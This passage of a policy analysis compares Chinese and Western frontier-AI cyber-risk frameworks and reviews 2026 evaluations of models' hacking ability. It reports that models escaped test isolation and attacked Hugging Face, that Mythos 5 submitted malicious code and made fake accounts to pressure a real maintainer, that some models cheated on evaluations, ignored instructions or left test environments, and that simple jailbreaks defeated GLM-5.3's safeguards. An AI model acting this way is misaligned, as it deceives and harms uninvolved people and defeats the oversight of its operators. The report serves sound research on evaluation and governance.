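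Yet the two documents define severe harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document's definition includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that closed a country's ports for a week and cost $5 billion would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. OpenAI lowered the financial threshold for severe harm by a factor of at least a hundred but barely changed the capability levels that trigger protections, so a model may well be able to help cause a billion-dollar loss before it reaches Tier 2.

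The law adds some outside pressure. OpenAI must report its assessment of each covered model and consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and violations are hard to prove when a company has promised only to act "as appropriate."

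### Protecting the models

The rules described so far support the common view that Western frameworks deal with AI-enabled cyberattack. Most of the same documents also require developers to secure their models, and some give model security at least as much space as cyberattack.

| Document | Security of AI systems | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (20 pages) | Two pages | One page of tiers and a short definition |
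| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A section of the appendix on safeguards, and a requirement at every threshold | One of three tracked dangers |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | About a page, and a shorter section later | Less than a page |
| EU Code, chapter on safety and security | One of ten commitments | One of four named risks |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Excluded | The whole report |

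Length is only a rough guide, since the developers also spend many pages on testing and governance that apply to every danger. Still, only the Forum's report, which expressly leaves out measures to protect models from compromise, fits the common view.

OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires more than one person to approve access, screens staff and hires outsiders to try to break in. Google DeepMind has several levels of security for its weights and chooses among them based on how dangerous a model is. Both companies take these measures partly to prevent AI-enabled attacks, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards.

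The developers' frameworks cover less of AI security than China's Framework 3.0. OpenAI's two pages on the subject deal mostly with theft and unauthorized access, with little on poisoned training data or web pages that hijack an agent. Western governments and standards bodies address more of these threats. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand data poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. The Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities only in its preamble. In the United States, NIST's taxonomy is entirely about attacks on AI, and the first of the three parts of its draft cybersecurity profile is about securing AI systems.

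The claim that Western frameworks mainly address AI-enabled attack is therefore roughly true of developers' capability thresholds but false of Western rules as a whole. TC260's framework and the EU AI Act both devote more attention to attacks on AI than to AI-enabled attack. The contrast with China looks sharpest in comparisons between a Chinese government document and an American company's policy.

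Since August, OpenAI's security measures have also had to contain its own models. The company now isolates code written by its models from the internet and designs its networks so that compromising a single component is not enough to let a model out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that in the Hugging Face incident, models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. It asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the AI systems they control, so a leading Western developer is now asking for binding rules on the kind of risk that people usually associate with China.

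### Companies that judge themselves

The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra that were against its own interest. But it objected that OpenAI had defined the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and carried out the assessment itself. Outsiders could not tell whether the label matched any other developer's. The institute wants a public registry of models that cross such thresholds, with the evidence for each rating. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* made a similar criticism of Google DeepMind. It welcomed the tracked levels and a stronger security standard, but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

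OpenAI later announced, in November's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards, and its own monitoring. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. This partly answers the objection, because outsiders can find out whether the protections work, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

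In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organization, published grades for the frameworks of twelve AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that others already use.

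All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These findings matter for cyberattack because a threshold limits a company only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it and what has to happen next.

The grades need some caution because the benchmark comes from SaferAI's own earlier work and scoring involves judgement. The study measures written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. It covers catastrophic risks in general and predates Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's document for the EU Code. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Google DeepMind similarly justifies keeping discretion on the grounds that the science of assessing AI risk is still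 developing, so some "subjective analysis" is unavoidable.

That defence is weaker where companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it can take into account that other public models are as capable and have few protections. Each company could then justify its release by pointing to another's, as with Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier.

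OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If two competitors both followed this rule, the one with weaker safeguards could not cite the other to justify weakening them further, but the stricter one could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than its rival's.

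## What Western tests of offensive capability have found

AI models have become far better at hacking since early 2025, when a Gemini model solved 11 of 50 challenges set by Google DeepMind. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network by itself, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. By October, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had also completed multi-stage attacks in simulated networks. But these tests measure different things, and the evidence does not fully support some popular conclusions.

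### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues designed Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation around the cost of attacking. They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. An evaluator can similarly track the cost of a fixed basket of attacks.

To choose attacks for the basket, they combined the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks with records of past breaches. They picked seven patterns that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, floods of traffic that make a service fail, interception of messages, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites.

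Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks using timelines of real attacks from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches, and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills needed at those bottlenecks, using 50 challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. The challenges were unpublished, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. The model could issue up to thirty commands per challenge.

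The model solved both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on the same approach. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and 30% at writing malware, but only 6% at exploiting flaws. Many evaluators test only exploitation, so they would have missed the skills this model was best at.

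Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model lowers an attacker's costs, but they report success rates and infer from them where costs might fall. A model that hides an intrusion 40% of the time may save an attacker a lot of work, or it may save very little if each failure alerts the victim.

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for general readers, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That was a broad conclusion to base on one fast, inexpensive model, and later models soon made it obsolete.

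### Capture-the-flag tasks become too easy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest, the expert tasks, usually require ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level.

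Such tasks are easy to repeat and have a definite answer, so they are useful for comparing models on a single skill, such as breaking a cipher or reverse-engineering a program. But a model that can do each step of an attack separately may still fail to carry out the whole attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time an expert needs, which AISI staff record or estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year.

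Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not measure by how much because its tasks were too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit this low so that results stay comparable over the years. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon for them. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, so the estimates also depend on people's guesses about how long the others take.

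### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking full control. AISI usually gives it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
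| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not stated | 6 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The averages are more informative than the completion counts, because with ten attempts per model, chance could explain the difference between three completions and six. Kimi K3's single success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 also changed between tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two completions in the first round.

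AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the result is not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version finished the range in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same product name, so a government that tests a model before release may be testing a weaker version than users later receive.

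These results show that some models can take over a small, poorly defended network on their own once they have been given access. They do not show that a model could take over a well-run bank, because the ranges have no defenders or security software that blocks attacks, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 in AISI's tests. At that price, a criminal whose model succeeded one time in ten would spend about $850 per success, provided that alarms from the nine failed runs did not lead anyone to investigate. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and live responses to attacks.

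### The dispute over Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the model to selected organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Some security specialists were sceptical. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement a marketing stunt. The argument was over whether older models could already do most of what Mythos did.

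Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. The debate often treated the two as one skill.

The evidence on exploit development favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). These intervals overlap, but the gap between the models is clearer on harder tests such as ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and gives credit for each stage towards a complete exploit.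 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, with 71% against 66%.

So sceptics who said the two models were about equal were right about some tests. Epoch AI also found that some early results came from a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, so people had been comparing different models under one name.

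Models' skill at finding flaws is harder to judge. Every benchmark that Epoch AI found for it was already too easy, so it looked at real software. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and more searching would find more flaws even if the models were no better at it. The figures cannot separate the effect of more searching from that of better models.

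The results were weaker for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data that developers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

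Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal in practice. If 900 of 1,000 reported flaws are false alarms, defenders and attackers alike will spend most of their time checking those 900.

### People with and without AI

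Apart from the company reports, all these tests measure a model working alone, so they capture offensive uplift only indirectly. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Meta's CyberSecEval 3 as a test in which human operators work with a model. But none of the main 2026 findings on Mythos or its rivals comes from a controlled comparison of people working with and without the model.

This leaves a gap because most Western developers' thresholds refer to how much a model helps beginners. A test in which a model attacks alone can substitute for an uplift study if the model does everything, since a beginner then only has to ask. It is a poor substitute if the model needs guidance. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the new phase of AI-powered security might depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct the models and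 check their output. In that case, experts would gain more from Mythos than beginners.

Criminals may also not need the capabilities that the hardest tests measure. Sanabria, a security practitioner, argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks. By September he had seen no rise in the use of zero-day vulnerabilities, which he attributes to attackers still earning enough money from flaws that are years old. A model's higher ExploitBench score might therefore have little effect on ordinary crime, while better phishing messages, which ExploitBench does not test, might have a large effect. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

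### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of a series of Chinese models cover both kinds of cyber risk. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This finding is about the security of AI systems, which supposedly concerns China more than the West. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST calls only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

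By July 2026, the Chinese models were stronger and their results were more mixed. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score. But it resisted hijacking well. CAISI tested it in a simulated office where some emails, calendar events and documents contained hidden instructions, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American models.

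CAISI may be biased, because it is a government agency comparing its own country's models with foreign ones, and its reports sort models by nationality. The favourable result on hijacking is some evidence that it publishes what it finds. The test conditions were also reasonably fair. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so no data went to Zhipu. For the hacking tests, it switched off the filters that surround American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so all the capability scores could be slightly low.

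To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI first sent it 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used known tricks for getting around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-development tasks without any criminal framing, and it refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals on offensive tasks. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have called the safeguards good, although a criminal could get help by not stating the purpose.

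NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test later that month. The model did not reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average. A model can therefore score 32% by getting partway through many exploits without completing any. NIST also reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2, three points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little.

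### Five assessments of GLM-5.3

Zhipu itself gave the first warning about its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at this that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Selected security firms got access first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

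| Who tested it | What they tested | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, the developer | Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Above Anthropic's Fable 5 |
| CAISI, US government | Hacking ability overall | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind US models |
| Anthropic, a competitor | Building working attacks on flaws | 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos |
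| Irregular, a security research firm | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Turning Firefox security fixes into attacks | Worked for six releases | None given |

Zhipu's own score on CyberGym is the least informative. Epoch AI had already judged in June that the strongest models were close to the maximum on that test, so a high score no longer distinguishes very capable models from good ones.

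Irregular's test is closer to a real attack. Its scenarios draw on actual incidents and require a model to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover from mistakes. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, calls GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard, though it suits a threat from attackers who can try repeatedly. It also makes the result hard to compare with the average success rates that Epoch AI collected from developers for Irregular's benchmark, which were 37% for Claude Mythos 5 and 29% for Mythos Preview.

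Irregular also found that memorized code affects many tests of vulnerability discovery. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can spot a change without understanding why it is a flaw. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so. Closed models also use memorized code, and cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the model. High scores on familiar software may therefore be weak evidence that a model can find flaws in a company's private programs.

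Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before the update reaches users. In that interval, anyone can use the fix to locate the flaw, even without the skill to discover it themselves. Epoch AI's *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. This gives software makers a reason to shorten the interval between publishing a fix and delivering the update.

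In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and had kept its own Mythos Preview from the public, so a finding that open release is dangerous supports its commercial choices. But Irregular also saw no refusals in any of its 13 scenarios. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

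Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's results, and the AsiaOne report includes no comment from Chinese officials. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that he expected its leading laboratories to take corrective measures. The closest thing to a reply is Zhipu's warning in August. The company agreed with its critics that the model was very good at hacking, but not about whether a two-week delay was enough. Moonshot went further in October by removing hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

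### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on individual tasks but nearly seven on the range, perhaps because it could not keep track of a long attack. AISI did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be shorter.

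CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best models by about four months, while *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, puts the gap at six or seven. The difference matters because the best models improved greatly between the two dates. GLM-5.3 was released in August. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared four months earlier, in April, and the best models in January and February were much weaker. If CAISI's estimate is right, anyone can now download a model with abilities close to those that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in spring, but if the estimate based on Epoch AI's index is right, that is not yet possible.

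Anthropic's result, 12% against 14%, fits CAISI's estimate, but it covers only building exploits, and Zhipu had trained its model on closely related tasks. An index that averages many tests would reduce the effect of one unusually strong skill. Both figures could therefore be accurate for what they measure, and a defender worried about exploits should plan around the shorter one.

A model's price matters as well as its ability. AISI estimated that a full-length range run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was much less capable, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6.

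### Tests that reached real systems

In two cases in July 2026, models under test acted against real people and organizations outside the test. In the first, an internal OpenAI test, models got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes the same attack as more serious, saying that the model found new flaws by itself and broke into systems in everyday use. It uses the case to argue that the United States should speed up its own AI-driven offence. The two accounts are compatible if the model got in and Hugging Face then drove it out.

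The second case happened at AISI. RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test and tried to deceive real people. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), AISI noticed when its security monitoring flagged an unusual outside connection. Staff then stopped the running tests and quarantined the systems.

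Both models had internet access, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. Evaluators have good reason to do this, but it creates the conditions in which a mistake is most dangerous. Isolating the model completely would be safer but would make the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

AISI had seen signs of trouble earlier. In an experiment it described in April, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. In July, AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating distorts the results, because a model that finds the answer elsewhere gets credit for an attack it never carried out. It is also a security problem if the model takes the answer from another organization's computer.

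AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. It also replayed the scenario to investigate the cause. In October it reported that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So the model had not simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, took such unsanctioned actions in AISI's simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

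OpenAI responded to its own incident mainly by introducing stricter isolation and monitoring in August. The AsiaOne report describes no comparable case involving a Chinese model. It notes that Reuters had found at least 20 studies of deception and rule-breaking by agents built on Chinese models, but no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Kimi K3 leaving a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers, unless Reuters counted only cases where operators could no longer stop the agent.

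## Where the two sides still differ

TC260 and the main Western developers now list most of the same cyber dangers, but people disagree about what this shows. Someone who thinks the gap has closed can cite the new category in Framework 3.0, and a sceptic can reply that naming a risk doesn't mean anyone will test for it. They also disagree about which attacker each side has in mind, whether any rule works once a model's weights are public, and whether the two sides have different priorities despite their similar lists.

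### From a named risk to a required test

The most systematic comparison supports the sceptics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Siddiqui and colleagues analysed more than forty Chinese and American policy documents in their original languages. They found that American laboratories defined "dangerous capabilities" and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The comparison is at least a year old, so it predates Shanghai AI Laboratory's second round of tests and Moonshot's removal of hacking material. The paper also cites the AI Frontiers project, which saw "closer convergence" between the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations and American ones. Both findings can be true if the Shanghai laboratory tests thoroughly and most Chinese companies do not.

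Chinese testing goes beyond what the national standard requires. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattack. In the Tsinghua report by Lu and colleagues, the legal scholar Li Qiang describes a voluntary scheme under which 18 companies disclosed their safety practices, including how they simulate attacks on their own models. Li also recommends restricting the deployment of high-risk models, but the recommendation appears in a list that does not distinguish measures China has taken from those it could take, so it does not show that such a rule exists.

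China could fairly easily add a hacking test to its existing registration process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* examines how the government could extend its requirements for generative AI to make tests of dangerous capabilities compulsory. Western developers run such tests, but no official has to approve the results before release.

The next revision of China's registration standard would be good evidence of whether the new category has consequences. Adding a hacking test that could delay registration would show that it does. If TC260 published two more versions of the framework and the standard still had no such test, the sceptics would look right. The Western equivalent would be a regulator stopping or punishing a release that the developer considered acceptable.

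### One model under both sets of rules

Lantern is a hypothetical model that writes code well, and all the figures for it here are invented. A company in China and a Western company own identical versions of it, and both want to offer it as a public chatbot. The Western company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is large enough for California's law to apply.

| Step | Provider in China | Developer in the West |
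|---|---|---|
| Decide what to look for | Use the national standard's 31 risks in a model's output | Set its own threshold for cyber offence |
| Test answers | Ask 1,000 questions; at least 90% of answers must be acceptable | No common pass mark |
| Test refusals | Ask 300 questions; the model must refuse at least 95% | Test the safeguards that its own framework requires |
| Test hacking ability | No prescribed test | Assess it against the company's threshold |
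| Secure the model | Check for back doors, audit code, monitor for injection attacks | Protect the model and its hardware from attack and theft |
| Report | Submit the assessment to the regulator with the registration | Report to the EU AI Office; publish its framework in California |

The Chinese provider starts with the training data, then asks Lantern the 1,000 questions. Only 880 answers (88%) are acceptable, so Lantern fails, mostly because it repeats claims about Chinese history that the standard forbids. The provider filters the data, retrains the model and gets 930 acceptable answers. Lantern also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The provider then fixes two flaws in its software, finds no back door and files its report. The regulator registers the service, although nobody has checked whether Lantern can break into a server.

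The Western developer begins by working out how criminals might use Lantern. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the EU Code, gives companies a model for writing their own frameworks. The developer then weakens Lantern's refusals, gives it hacking tools and finds that Lantern completes 40% of the test attacks. If the company decides that this result reaches its threshold, it has to add the protections it promised; otherwise, it can go ahead with its ordinary safeguards. It reports its assessment in either case, and no rule requires it to fix Lantern's answers about Chinese history.

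The two companies have found different faults in the same model. If they exchanged reports, the Chinese provider would learn something that matters to every hospital and bank in China, while the Western developer would learn mainly that it could not register Lantern there.

If the Chinese company instead publishes only the weights and offers no public service, it can skip the assessment, unless China's draft export controls end up covering such releases. The Western developer would still need to carry out an assessment under the EU Code, but its own threshold would determine what it had to do about the result.

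### Why one test is not enough

Suppose Lantern accepts 5% of requests to carry out an attack and succeeds at 40% of those it accepts. A single request then has a 2% chance of success (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). Over 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the attacker has the weights and removes the safeguards, each try has a 40% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in three tries is 78%.

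A refusal test would measure only the 5%, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 95%. That is exactly the Chinese standard's pass mark, even if every question in the test concerned hacking. A capability test would measure only the 40%, and the result would be the same whether the company kept control of the model or gave it away.

Comparing Lantern with two other invented models shows how each test can rank them wrongly.

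| Invented model | Requests accepted | Success when accepted | At least one success in 20 tries, safeguards on | Success per try, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 5% | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| Anvil | 50% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Needle | 1% | 60% | 11% | 60% |

Anvil has the worst refusal score because it complies with half of all criminal requests. But it is so weak at hacking that, while the safeguards are in place, its users succeed less often than Lantern's. Needle is the best at hacking, yet Lantern is about three times as dangerous as Needle when the developer controls the service. Once the weights are public, the capability test ranks the models' danger correctly, with Needle first and Anvil far behind. Evaluators therefore need to know how a company will release a model before they can interpret its refusal or capability score.

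The 33% depends on the 20 tries being independent, which they rarely would be in practice. If Lantern always gives the same response to the same wording, an attacker who repeats one request 20 times has only about a 5% chance, because success depends almost entirely on whether that wording gets through. A cleverer attacker who varies the wording until Lantern accepts, then reuses the version that worked, has about a 61% chance. A provider that bans the account after five tries cuts the chance to just under 10%, although the attacker may open another account.

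Targets also differ, so a 40% success rate could mean that Lantern always breaks into four companies in ten and never into the other six. In that case, repeatedly attacking one company with the safeguards removed would never raise the chance of success above 40%. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who can then fix the vulnerability. Evaluators who want a realistic figure therefore have to let testers learn from refusals, repeat attacks on the same target and record whether anyone would have noticed.

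### Limits on a model that anyone can download

Lantern's safeguards cut the success rate per try from 40% to 2%, but publishing the weights lets an attacker undo that reduction. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) argues that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that developers control. In Framework 3.0, TC260 recognizes the same weakness. The two sides disagree about whether rules can still do anything useful about it.

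In a chapter of the report by Lu and colleagues, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that published it, argues that the choice between open and closed models is too simple, and that governments and companies should ask which capabilities are safe to publish. Xiao proposes testing how non-specialists might misuse a model before release, bringing in outside experts, opening access in stages, and delaying release of the weights if safety research is not ready. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, also recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. On this issue, Xiao and CFG are closer to each other than either is to a developer that publishes everything.

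Xiao gives models with proven abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or in advanced deception as examples of what to restrict, but suggests that general reasoning and help with programming could be open. These examples omit hacking, although the chapter elsewhere names cyberattack among the main ways that criminals and terrorists might misuse AI. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that coding skill carries over to hacking, so an exemption for programming could also exempt a good deal of hacking ability.

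Other contributors to the Tsinghua report propose different measures. Sun Chenghao wants governments to make their own open-source companies responsible for models after release. He also suggests that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models. Lu Chuanying proposes an international convention, modelled on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for security reviews of open models. But Qi Haotian of Peking University warns against broad restrictions on the spread of capabilities. He argues that the worst dangers arise when capable tools are combined with weak policing and poor coordination, and he wants governments to improve policing and coordination first.

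Qi's approach would help against a gang that needs to rent computers or move money through a bank. It would do less against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine in a country whose police don't investigate. Sun's identity checks have a similar limit, since running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), fewer than 30% of the countries assessed had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source development, or for reporting incidents and near misses. China also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep publishing model weights. Martin reports that analysts see publishing them partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad.

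Researchers could settle part of the disagreement with an experiment. They could give a separate team a criminal gang's budget and a model whose developer had removed hacking material, then measure how much of the missing skill the team could restore. Removing the material would be worth requiring if the team needed months and a large data centre. If it needed only a weekend and a few hundred dollars, the only effective limit would be to withhold the weights of the most capable models. Either result would apply equally to Chinese, American and European developers.

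### Which attacker each side has in mind

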